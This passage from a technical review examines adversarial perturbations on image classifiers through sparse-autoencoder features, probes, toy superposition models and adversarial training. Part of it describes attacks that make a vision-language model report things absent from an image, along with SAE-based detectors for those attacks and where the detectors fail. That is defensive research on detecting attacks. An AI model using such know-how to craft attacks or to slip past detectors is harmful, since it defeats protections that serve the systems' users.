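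In layer 1, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 6.2 for clean images and 2.6 under PGD. Nearly all attacked photographs activate about 42 early features, while the number varies more among clean ones. This could happen if the perturbation adds fine texture to plain areas such as sky, which activate few features in a clean image, though random noise might do the same.

Gorton and Lewis report no noise control for these counts, so we can't tell from their table how much of the increase is specific to attacks. They also don't state the perturbation budget, the type of SAE, or which network they attacked, although they had trained SAEs on both ordinary and robust ResNet-18s. They presumably used a ReLU SAE, since the counts vary between conditions. Their methods section lists SAEs for the four residual stages, but the table also has a row for conv1.

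The mismatch in layer widths also makes it unclear what share of the dictionary the counts represent. With eight dictionary entries per channel, the last stage of a standard ResNet-18 would have 4,096 candidate features, but the width of 2,048 that Gorton and Lewis state would give 16,384. The 351 features active under PGD are 8.6% of the smaller dictionary and 2.1% of the larger one. The ratio of 2.79 is the same either way, but another group would have to guess several settings to reproduce it.

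### Attacked images compared with noisy ones

Stevinson and colleagues included the missing control in their comparison of original, attacked and noisy images. They first published this comparison in 2025, in an earlier version of their paper titled *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They used the CLIP model ViT-B/32, which cuts each image into square patches and keeps one vector per patch, plus a CLS token, an extra vector that gathers information about the whole image. They used one set of SAEs for the CLS token and another for the average of the patch vectors.

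Plots for several of the 12 layers show how many features are active in each condition and how strongly those features activate on average. Other plots show the overlap between original and attacked images beside the overlap between original and noisy ones.

However, they don't draw a conclusion from these graphs. They don't report average counts or overlaps, or say whether attacked images activate more features than noisy ones or how the mean activation changes with depth. They present the appendix as a preliminary test of whether the method is feasible. The appendix therefore provides a good experimental design, but no result to compare with the 2.79 from ResNet-18.

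The graphs show that the choice of threshold would matter a great deal. At a threshold of 0.001, the patch SAEs have several thousand active features per image. In layer 4 of ResNet-18, PGD added 225 features to a clean count of 126, but the same increase would barely change a count of 5,000. Results from the last layer, layer 11, also need care because the SAE features there leave out some of the information that the classifier needs. When the researchers replaced clean activations with the SAE's reconstruction, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.86 at layer 11 and to 0.99 at layers 2, 5 and 8.

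Noise may change the feature counts even when the label stays the same. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) cites earlier findings that CLIP's output vector gets longer as an image gets noisier. If activations inside the network also grow, more features will cross a fixed threshold, whether or not the noise is adversarial.

A large change in the SAE code can also occur without a wrong answer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* compares SAE codes for original and blurred photographs, before and after training a classifier further on blurred images. The extra training raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, but the cosine similarity between the codes for an original and its blurred copy had almost the same distribution as before. This is a reason not to treat the size of a change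 as a measure of its importance, though attacks may behave differently because, unlike blur, they are optimised against the network.

### Concepts of the target class

A count can't show whether an attack that makes a classifier mistake a lemon for a tomato also activates the network's features for tomatoes. *Analysing Adversarial Attacks with Linear Probing* (Poupart, Kerboua and colleagues, 2024) studied this question with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activation whether a concept is present. People choose and label the concept in advance, so its meaning is clearer than that of an SAE feature, at least in principle.

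Poupart and colleagues built classifiers for 36 kinds of fruit and vegetables on top of CLIP's image encoder. Two annotators labelled the images with simple concepts such as colours, shapes and backgrounds. The researchers then trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer. They attacked images with a repeated form of FGSM, which is essentially PGD, and tracked the probes' outputs as the attack progressed.

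An attack that pushed a photograph of a lemon towards "tomato" gradually lowered the probe reading for an oval shape in layer 11, the last layer, and raised the reading for a sphere. The sphere reading didn't change in layers 0 and 6. When a tomato was pushed towards "lemon", the sphere reading disappeared in layer 11. Pushing a lemon towards "banana" left the reading for yellow unchanged in all three layers. In these examples, the attacks changed the readings for shapes that distinguish the two classes but not for a colour that both classes share.

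Poupart and colleagues suggest using such disagreements between layers to detect attacks. In one attacked image, a concept's probability rose to 0.8 by layer 8 and fell to zero by layer 10. The probes would normally keep detecting a simple concept that was really in the image, so a sudden disappearance in a late layer is suspicious. They describe this idea as early and not fully supported.

The evidence comes from a handful of images, and the probes may not measure the features they are named for. If most round objects in the training set are tomatoes or a few similar fruits, a "sphere" probe in a late layer may have learned to recognise those classes instead of their shape. A higher probe output would then show only that the classifier now labels the image a tomato. Training the probe without tomatoes would help separate the two explanations. The steady readings in early layers are also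 weak evidence that nothing changed there, because the sphere probe was less accurate in those layers even on clean images.

A concept can also survive when the label changes. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) measures the strength of concepts in CIFAR-10 images before and after an FGSM attack that makes the classifier label aeroplanes as birds. The strength of the "airplane" concept changed only slightly, so a small change in the balance between concepts may be enough to produce the wrong label.

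### Features that different attacks share

Detecting attacks is another way to study the features involved. If a feature selected with one attack also detects another, the two attacks must share some internal effect. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* tests this with a detector called SAEgis, in a model that answers questions about images. The attacks are designed to make the model describe something that isn't in the picture, so the results may not carry over exactly to a classifier.

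The experimenters attached sparse autoencoders at nine places in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. At each place, they selected the 256 features whose activity increased most between 800 clean images and 100 attacked ones. Their detector counts how many of these 256 are active, averaged over the parts of the image. It flags an image if the count is higher than for 98% of a separate set of clean images.

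The SAEgis count differs from L0, the total number of active features. Its TopK SAEs keep 64 features for each part of the image, so L0 can't rise above 64 for any part. A high SAEgis count is evidence that some active features have replaced others, and it neither supports nor contradicts the increase in L0 that Gorton and Lewis found.

The researchers used three attacks, SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. In the first block of the image encoder, each attack's list of 256 features shares many features with the other two. The lists for M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which work in similar ways, are nearly identical there and stay similar in deeper layers. The SSA-CWA list shares fewer and fewer features with the other two as depth increases.

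The choice of layer affects how well the detector works on an attack it hasn't seen. With features selected on SSA-CWA, the detector caught 91 of 100 images altered by M-Attack when it used an SAE in the first block. It caught only 35 with an SAE in the projection layer, which passes information from the image encoder to the language model. On medical images, the figures were 83 and 30. Averaging the counts from three layers raised the number caught to 99 for the ordinary images and 90 for the medical ones, so the projection layer adds useful information even though it does badly alone.

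The features also carry over between kinds of picture. For each attack, the projection-layer features selected on each of two sets of everyday photographs include a substantial number of those selected on medical images. In the setting where the researchers varied the number of features, the detector needed at least 128 to catch attacks reliably, so the signal seems to be spread over many features.

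### Early and late layers

The ResNet-18 counts partly fit this pattern. In both networks, the attacks' effects are more alike in early layers than in late ones. In ResNet-18, FGSM and PGD increase the count by 29% and 28% in layer 1, but by 2% and 179% in layer 4. A likely explanation is that early features respond to edges and fine texture, which most small perturbations disturb, while later features depend more on where a particular attack pushes the activation.

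The probe results are compatible with this, even though the sphere reading changed only in the last layer. An attack can add texture that activates early features without adding anything an early probe would detect as a sphere. The number of active features and the strength of a named concept can therefore start to change at different depths.

The evidence for a large increase in the number of features in late layers is much weaker. It comes from one network and one attack, PGD, and the SAEgis results can't confirm it because the total is capped. Gorton and Lewis attribute the increase to interference accumulating from layer to layer, but part of it may come from the steps PGD takes after the label has changed. Comparing the two attacks on images where both had only just changed the label would help separate these explanations.

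FGSM could have changed layer 4 in ways that the small increase doesn't show. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* reports that FGSM clearly shifts CLIP's output vectors for Tiny-ImageNet images, even with small perturbation budgets. If something similar happens in ResNet-18, FGSM may replace many late features while hardly changing their number.

### When clean and attacked images have similar counts

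The failures of SAEgis show that its features are far from specific to attacks. In one test, the experimenters selected features and set the threshold on everyday photographs, then applied the detector to medical images. It caught 92 of 100 images attacked with SSA-CWA, but only 69% of its alarms were correct. This implies false alarms on about 41 of 100 clean medical images, though the threshold was meant to allow about two. The selected features were more active on clean medical images than on clean photographs.

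With M-Attack and the same two datasets, medical images instead activated fewer of the selected features than the photographs did, so the threshold was too high and the detector missed 34 of the 100 attacked images. Setting the threshold on clean medical images should reduce both kinds of error.

The projection layer caught only 35 of 100 M-Attack images, and a new threshold would not help. The clean images behaved as expected, but the attacked images activated too few of the features that the experimenters had selected using SSA-CWA, so the counts for clean and attacked images overlapped. A low count is therefore poor evidence that an image is clean if it may have been attacked by a method that was not used to select the features.

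Detection also works without SAEs. The experimenters tried a simpler method that compares a layer's ordinary activations with the average clean activation and the average attacked one. With three layers combined and no change of dataset or attack, this method did slightly better than SAEgis. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 98.0, against 97.3. When the dataset changed, the simpler method scored 82.2 and SAEgis scored 94.4, so the sparse features carry over better to new kinds of image. The tests included no clean images with added noise, so they don't show whether the detector would mistake ordinary noise for an attack.

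*Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) went further in a related experiment on robots, partly suppressing a feature that tracks attacks. The robots' models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The attack is a visible patch in the image, a much larger local change than the perturbations in the other studies. The researchers trained an SAE on clean recordings, switched the patch on and off while the robot worked in simulation, and found several features whose activity followed it. They then chose the feature that followed it most consistently and subtracted part of that feature's contribution from the activations.

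The model π0.5 completed 26.0% of its tasks when the patch appeared ten times per attempt. This rose to 32.4% when a detector switched the subtraction on only during suspected attacks. But when Horiba and colleagues applied the subtraction all the time and showed no patch, the robot's success rate fell from 54.4% to 35.2%. Because the amount subtracted is proportional to the feature's own activation, the feature that best tracked the attack must also have been active on clean images.

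## Why a small perturbation can activate many features

PGD nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage of ResNet-18, and Gorton and Lewis attribute the increase to interference. In their account, an attacker changes one feature's measured value by slightly activating many others whose directions overlap with it. Experiments on small networks with known features support this account well, but the evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. A rival explanation is that attacks exploit fragile patterns in the images themselves.

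### How small pushes add up

The interference from one feature is its strength multiplied by its overlap with the feature being read. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. If an attacker raises one of them by 0.05, the target's reading rises by 0.005, which is too little to matter. If the attacker raises all 100, the reading rises by 0.5, although the target feature has not changed. Where an overlap is negative, the attacker lowers the feature instead. If the signs of the 100 changes were random, the reading would typically change by only about 0.05.

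As Gorton and Lewis note, subtracting a constant before the ReLU only partly protects the network. Subtracting 0.2 would remove a false reading of 0.05 but leave 0.3 of the attacker's 0.5.

The interference account uses the same arithmetic as Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation for pixels, but their explanation holds even if the network needs all its weights. The interference account adds that some of the network's sensitivity is useless and exists only because its features have to share dimensions.

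How much this extra sensitivity helps the attacker depends on the norm. If an attacker could set feature strengths directly, with a max-norm budget of 0.05, pushing only the target would change its reading by 0.05, while pushing all 101 features would change it by 0.55. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the combined size of 100 pushes of 0.05, pushing only the target would change its reading by 0.5, and the best mixture of pushes would change it by about 0.71. Interference therefore multiplies the effect by 11 under the max norm but by only 1.4 under the Euclidean norm. These figures are only an illustration, because real attackers control pixels instead of features.

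If all 101 features were inactive before, pushing the 100 would raise L0 by 101 at a threshold of 0.001 but by only 1 at a threshold of 0.1.

Gorton and Lewis argue that the effect compounds over layers, because false readings in one layer are inputs to the next and can alter more features there. If 100 features in one layer had false readings of 0.5, and each fed the same feature in the next layer with an unwanted weight of 0.1, that feature's false reading would be 5. In practice, one perturbation would have to produce all 100 false readings at once, and a change that increases one may reduce another. The toy models that provide most of the evidence for interference can't be used to test for compounding, since they have only one hidden layer.

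### More superposition, more vulnerability

Elhage and colleagues first demonstrated the link in the toy models described earlier, which compress a list of features and then recover it. Without superposition, the output for the first feature depends on the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights look more like (1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, …), and each small weight gives an attacker another way to change the output. More training data would not remove these weights, because superposition is the best solution when features are sparse.

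The researchers allowed perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's Euclidean length. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Ordinary gradient attacks had trouble with very sparse inputs, because a ReLU that outputs zero also has a gradient of zero. They instead calculated the best attack on each output feature and used the most harmful one.

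Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. They avoided the gradient problem by adding a little noise to the input before taking one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension. When they repeated the test with the calculated attacks, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

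With the gradient attack, the rise in vulnerability was clearly interrupted once, by a drop where the networks arranged their features in opposed pairs. Gorton and Lewis leave the reason open, but suggest that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others. One possible reason is that raising one feature in a pair can only lower the other's reading, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The drop means that vulnerability doesn't depend only on the number of features per dimension.

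Both experiments control superposition by changing how sparse the data are, which also changes the inputs under attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change in the inputs should work against their result, since sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active to transmit an attack. A second objection is that representing more features gives an attacker more targets, whether or not the features overlap. Answering this objection requires comparing networks that represent similar numbers of features but have different amounts of room for them.

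### The best attack on a small linear network

Stevinson and colleagues provide such networks. In their task, each input is a list of numbers, each of which counts as evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The network multiplies the input by a matrix Wₑ to get a short vector h of length m, then scores each class by taking the dot product of h with that class's vector w. The researchers can recompute the correct label after any change to the input, and they count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's prediction but not the correct label.

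The best attack on this network has an exact formula. To move an input from class j to class k, the attacker wants to raise the difference between the two scores:

zₖ − zⱼ = (wₖ − wⱼ)·h

A perturbation δ changes h by Wₑδ, so it changes the difference by

(wₖ − wⱼ)·Wₑδ = δ·Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

If the Euclidean length of δ is fixed, this dot product is largest when the two vectors point the same way. The best perturbation is therefore

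δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Column i of Wₑ is the direction vᵢ of input i in the compressed layer, so the attack changes input i in proportion to vᵢ·(wₖ − wⱼ). An input unrelated to either class still changes if its direction overlaps more with one class vector than with the other. If all the class directions were perpendicular, the attack would change only the evidence for classes j and k, and it could succeed only by making the whole input a real member of class k.

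Stevinson and colleagues illustrate the formula with two networks that each have three classes in two dimensions. In the trained networks, the direction that represents evidence for a class nearly matches the vector used to read out that evidence, so one vector v per class can stand for both. In both examples, v₁ is (1, 0) and v₂ is (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 pushes along v₂ − v₁ = (−1, 1).

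In Model A, v₃ is (1, 1)/√2. Its dot product with (−1, 1) is zero, so the attack does not change the evidence for class 3. Class 3 overlaps equally with the other two classes, so changing its evidence would move both of their scores together. In Model B, v₃ is (1, −1)/√2, and the dot product is −√2, or about −1.41. The attack changes the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions −1, 1 and −1.41, so the largest change is to class 3, which is neither the source nor the target. Lowering the evidence for class 3 lowers the score of class 1 and raises the score of class 2. For the same budget, the attack shifts the difference between these two scores 41% further than in Model A.

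The two models have the same number of classes per dimension, so this ratio can't predict which features an attack will use. The features used also depend on the attack. In Model A, an attack from class 1 to class 3 changes the evidence for class 2 more than anything else.

Stevinson and colleagues then compared the formula with the perturbations that PGD found. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions had a similarity of about zero. The close match is weaker evidence for interference than it looks, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of zₖ − zⱼ is exactly Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ). The formula would therefore predict the direction of the attack even in a network without superposition. An independent replication in 2026 found that when the network had enough dimensions for every class, attacks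 still pointed in the predicted direction but failed to cross the decision boundary.

The replication also used a stricter baseline, random directions that happened to change the network's answer. Their similarity with the formula was 0.64 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.43 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.21 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. PGD's similarity was 1.00 in all three settings, slightly higher than in the original study, probably because the replicators let each search continue after the answer first changed.

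Varying the room available for features gives better evidence for interference. The table gives the percentage of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack.

| Classes per dimension | Width 2, Stevinson and colleagues | Width 2, replication | Width 5, Stevinson and colleagues | Width 5, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
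| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

The exact figures differ, partly because the replicators trained for longer and searched harder for attacks, but accuracy decreases from top to bottom in every column. The table also shows that this drop isn't simply due to more features giving the attacker more to attack. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions but 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions, even though the attacker had more classes to exploit in the second case. The corresponding figures in the replication were 18.7% and 70.5%.

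Interference can also explain why an attack made for one network sometimes fools another. If two networks arrange their features in the same way, up to a rotation, the formula gives the same attack for both. When Stevinson and colleagues used uncorrelated inputs, networks trained from different random seeds arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When they correlated the inputs so that each class tended to appear with its neighbours in a ring, the networks learned similar arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred. The replicators found the same trend.

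### Vision transformers with a narrow last layer

To look for interference in image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer, or bottleneck, added just before the class scores. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the bottleneck had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. For each successful attack from a source class s to a target class t, they compared two profiles across the other classes, leaving out s and t because any attack must affect them. The first profile gives the side effect that interference should have on each class c, calculated from the last layer's weights alone as wᶜ·(wₜ − wₛ). The second uses the gradient of each class's score to measure how far the actual change in the pixels pushes towards that class.

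| Bottleneck width | Average overlap between class vectors | Correlation between profiles | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With a narrow bottleneck, the weights predict the side effects of an attack well. In one example, a perturbation that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as expected from the arrangement of the class vectors. The prediction becomes much worse as the bottleneck widens, although the correlation fell less on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

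The poor clean accuracy of the narrowest network doesn't explain the trend. In a ResNet-50 with the same kind of bottleneck, clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%, while the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33. The trend also appeared in transformers without an extra layer. As Stevinson and colleagues increased the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

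But a high correlation is easier to get in a narrow layer. To raise the target's score relative to the source's, a perturbation must shift h in a direction within 90 degrees of wₜ − wₛ. In two dimensions, random directions in that range have an average cosine of 0.64 with wₜ − wₛ, and the average is lower in more dimensions. If the class vectors are spread fairly evenly, the correlation between the profiles roughly equals this cosine. A fair baseline for the 0.89 is therefore closer to 0.64 than to zero, and part of the later fall would probably occur with any perturbation that changed the label. Testing successful random perturbations, as the replicators did in the toy model, would show how large that part is.

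The last column of the table is a bigger problem for the interference account. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 dimensions cut the overlap between class vectors by a factor of five, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Even this small gain disappears when measured relative to clean accuracy. Assuming the network had correctly classified every surviving image before the attack, about 20% of the correctly classified images survived at width 2 and about 15% at width 10. In the toy networks, a similar change in the room per class raised accuracy under attack from 11.1% to 98.7%.

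Stevinson and colleagues argue that narrow networks are not vulnerable simply because they are worse networks. As width increased, accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, in step with clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack stayed flat. If a general loss of capacity were the cause, accuracy under attack should have risen too. This is reasonable evidence against that explanation, but it does not show that interference between class vectors is the cause, because reducing that interference should also have helped.

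Their more general answer is that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, so removing one weakness may leave others that are just as easy to exploit. The remaining weakness could be interference in the earlier layers, since widening the bottleneck doesn't widen those layers. The budget of 2/255 may also have been large enough to hide a real difference between the networks, and repeating the test with smaller budgets would settle that. So far, the experiments show that interference in the last layer influences the side effects of an attack, but not that it determines whether the attack succeeds.

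### Fragile patterns in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) locates the cause in the images instead of the network's geometry. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. This is broader than a direction in a layer, so "pattern" is clearer here. A pattern is useful if it correlates with the correct label on ordinary images, and robust if it still does after the worst perturbation within the budget. Patterns that are useful but not robust help a network classify clean images, so training only for accuracy does not penalize their use. An attacker can then reverse these patterns with changes a person would not notice.

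To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image so that a standard network assigned it to a random target class, then labelled the image with that class. The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person, so a picture of a dog might have the label "ship". Only the perturbations connect the images to their labels. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones. It reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

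They also ran a harder version in which each class had a fixed wrong label, so that a network relying on the visible content would learn to be consistently wrong. Accuracy on clean images was still 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the two experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with random labels on five sets of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. On one set of tissue images, accuracy was 59%, compared with 11% for guessing.

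This is hard to explain by accidental overlaps inside the first network. A second network would learn little about clean images from perturbations that exploited only those overlaps. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack contains interfering combinations of circuits that are useful in themselves. They may be right, but this would still mean that the perturbation carries real information about the target class, which is the main point of the rival account.

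Crawford and colleagues found that some attacks contain little that other networks respond to or can learn from. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network and tested the attacked images on four others that differed only in their random seeds. With a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks changed the other four networks' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between clean images of the two classes. With a budget of 8/255, only 0.2% of attacks had so little effect on the other networks. When they deliberately made attacks that did not transfer and trained new networks on them, accuracy on clean images was 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with fixed ones, about the same as guessing.

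Fragile patterns in the data should affect all five networks, so they can't easily explain the attacks that work on only one. Interference can explain them if the networks arrange some of their features differently, as the toy networks trained on uncorrelated inputs did. But Crawford and colleagues didn't measure interference, and a network can have other weaknesses that the rest don't share. Ilyas and colleagues also allow for causes besides fragile patterns.

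The two accounts may often describe the same attack. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A perturbation could use interference to increase the activation of a whisker feature, and whiskers are real evidence for a cat. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) found that, in a toy model, the weak features that adversarial training removed also interfered more with other features.

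### Which features each account expects an attack to activate

If interference is the main cause, an attack should activate features according to their overlap with the direction from the source class to the target class. Some of the activated features will be unrelated to either class. Many features will change only slightly, and others will weaken, as class 3 does in Model B. Gorton and Lewis saw part of this in their toy models, where clean inputs activated a few features with little overlap and attacked inputs activated many overlapping ones at once.

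If fragile patterns are the main cause, an attack should activate features that clean images of the target class also activate, even if a person can't tell what those features respond to. A lemon perturbed to be classified as a tomato, for example, should activate features that real tomatoes activate. The number of active features could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how many fragile patterns the attack adds and removes. Interference would naturally raise L0, as happens in ResNet-18, but fragile patterns could raise it too.

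A more direct test would find the features that are active on the attacked lemon but not on the original, and count how many are also active on clean tomatoes. Features that are active on neither clean lemons nor clean tomatoes would be evidence for interference, unless random noise also activates them. The probe experiment by Poupart and colleagues can't distinguish between the accounts, because the concept that appeared in the attacked lemon, a sphere, is also present in real tomatoes.

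Even the direct test could be ambiguous. Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds place similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together. Clean images of a target class may therefore also activate the features that overlap most with it, in which case both accounts would predict the same result. The clearest cases would be attacks that fool one network but not others trained on the same data, because an attack that exploits a fragile pattern all the networks learned should fool the others too.

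## How task complexity and network width change the number of features

If attacks exploit interference between features, training a network to resist attacks should make it represent fewer features, with less overlap. Elhage and colleagues made this prediction from their toy models. Bereska and colleagues tested it on image classifiers and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features in some networks but increased it in others, depending on how many classes the network had to tell apart and how wide it was.

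These results describe how adversarial training changes a network's feature count, but they don't show whether a network with more classes uses more features to begin with.

### The networks and the measurements

The experiments used three collections of small images, each with ten classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST contains clothing in the same greyscale format, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers also made easier tasks with two, three or five classes, presumably by leaving out images from the other classes.

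| Network | What varied | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | Width (8, 32, 128 or 512 units) and number of classes | MNIST |
| Convolutional, one layer | Width (8, 16, 32 or 64 filters) and number of classes | MNIST |
| Fully connected, several layers | Number of classes | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST |
| Convolutional, several layers | Number of classes | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST |
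| ResNet-18 | Width (a quarter of normal to double) | CIFAR-10 |

In a fully connected network, each unit receives every number from the layer before, so there are no filters that move across the image.

For each setting, the researchers trained an ordinary network and three robust ones, using PGD with budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They then calculated F, the effective number of features, for each layer, once on clean images and once on images attacked with the same budget used to train that network.

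### The normalised slope and the three hypotheses

To summarise the results for a layer, Bereska and colleagues fit a straight line to F as the training budget ε increases. They then divide the slope of the line, s, by F₀, the count in the ordinary network:

F ≈ a + sε

b = s / F₀

The normalised slope b is positive if adversarial training adds features and negative if it removes them. At the largest budget, 0.3, a slope of 2 means about 60% more features than in the ordinary network. Dividing by F₀ makes the slopes comparable across layers of different sizes. For a network with several layers, the researchers average the slopes, giving more weight to layers with more parameters.

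They tested three hypotheses. The first, "universal reduction", is the toy models' prediction that the slope is negative everywhere. The complexity hypothesis is that the slope falls as the task gets harder, and the capacity hypothesis is that it rises as the network gets wider. To test the complexity hypothesis, they numbered the tasks from 1 (two classes) to 4 (ten classes), which treats the step from two classes to three as equal to the step from five to ten.

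The line is fitted to the counts from clean and attacked images together. Both sets use the same four budgets, so the combined slope is the average of the two separate slopes. If F fell on clean images with a slope of −2 and rose on attacked images with a slope of 2, the combined slope would be zero, and adversarial training would seem to have no effect. Combining the counts also doubles the number of data points without adding any networks, so standard errors that treat these points as independent are too small.

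A straight line also summarises F poorly when F rises and then falls. Suppose F is 1.4 times the baseline at a budget of 0.1, 1.2 times at 0.2 and 0.9 times at 0.3. The normalised slope is −0.5, which suggests a loss of features, although two of the three robust networks have more features than the ordinary one.

### More classes

On two-class tasks, the slopes were consistently positive, and F rose to as much as twice its baseline value. On ten-class tasks, the slopes were negative, and F fell by up to 60%, particularly in early layers. On three-class tasks, F tended to rise at a budget of 0.1 and then fall below the baseline at 0.3. The reduction is therefore not universal, at least for F.

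Across the experiments, each step up in complexity lowered the normalised slope by 0.745 (standard error 0.122). Going from two classes to ten takes three steps, which lowers the slope by about 2.2. At a budget of 0.3, this is a drop equal to 67% of the baseline feature count. If adversarial training gave a two-class network 30% more features, the trend would predict 37% fewer in a similar ten-class network.

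This estimate combines only four sets of results, probably from the two kinds of network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The four sets differed by more than chance would easily explain (Q = 8.047, p = 0.045). Bereska and colleagues used a random-effects model, which allows for such differences, but four sets are too few to measure them well. Their significance test (p < 0.001) also didn't correct for the small number of sets. A test that does gives a p-value of about 0.009 and a 95% interval from about −1.13 to −0.36. The direction of the trend therefore looks fairly secure for these small networks, but its size seems uncertain.

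Most of the support for the trend comes from the convolutional networks, where the p-values were below 0.02. In the fully connected networks, the p-value was about 0.09, and two-class networks occasionally had fewer features than three-class ones. Fully connected networks also lost the most features in the first layer, while convolutional networks lost the most in the second. Bereska and colleagues have no explanation for these differences. They trained each network from only three random seeds, so a 95% interval around one of the plotted averages extends about 4.3 standard errors in each direction, compared with about two for a large sample.

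Fashion-MNIST is harder than MNIST, so the complexity hypothesis predicts lower slopes for it. The average difference was −1.467, in the predicted direction, but the reported uncertainty of ±0.156 doesn't match the other test results. If 0.156 is the standard error, the t-statistic should be about −9.4, but the paper reports −2.405. That t-statistic, its 7 degrees of freedom and the reported effect size of −0.85 are consistent if the researchers compared eight matched pairs. They imply a standard error of about 0.61 and a 95% confidence interval from −2.9 to just below zero. The evidence that Fashion-MNIST has lower slopes is therefore much weaker than "−1.467 ± 0.156" suggests.

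The plots show F only as a ratio to the ordinary network's count. Suppose adversarial training raised F from 20 to 40 in a two-class network and cut it from 100 to 40 in a ten-class one. The plots would show a doubling and a 60% drop, but not that the ten-class network started with five times as many features or that both networks ended with the same number. Without the raw counts, readers can't tell from this study how F grows with the number of classes. The ratios may also exaggerate the gains on easy tasks, because adding a few features to a small baseline produces a large percentage increase.

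### Wider networks

The narrowest single-layer networks lost features under adversarial training regardless of the number of classes, while the widest, with 512 units or 64 filters, gained features even on ten-class tasks. The normalised slope rose by 0.220 (standard error 0.037) for each unit increase in the logarithm of the width. If this is the natural logarithm, as in the ResNet-18 analysis, going from 8 units to 512 raises the slope by about 0.9, which changes the feature count by about 27% of the baseline at a budget of 0.3. This 64-fold increase in width therefore had less effect than going from two classes to ten.

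Some of the narrow networks may have lost features because training failed. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained MNIST networks of different sizes against PGD with a budget of 0.3. The smallest had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. Some small networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. A network like this doesn't need features that distinguish one digit from another, so F would probably fall.

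Bereska and colleagues don't report the accuracy of their trained networks, so this explanation remains possible for the versions with 8 units or 8 filters. A network that trained successfully at a budget of 0.1 but failed at 0.3 could also produce the rise and fall in three-class tasks.

Even when adversarial training succeeds, it can remove features for a reason specific to MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. An attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.3 leaves a black pixel (0) no brighter than 0.3 and a white pixel (1) no darker than 0.7. A network can therefore remove most of the perturbation by applying a threshold between these values to each pixel. Madry and colleagues found that a robust MNIST network had learned to do almost exactly this. It used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each had a single non-zero weight, so these filters acted as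 brightness thresholds.

A network that replaces its edge detectors with thresholds would have a lower F in that layer. Thresholding works less well as a defence on Fashion-MNIST, where more of the pixels are grey, and it doesn't explain why Bereska and colleagues found the largest losses in the second layer of their convolutional networks. Still, a change in F on MNIST may reflect thresholding, which wouldn't work on photographs.

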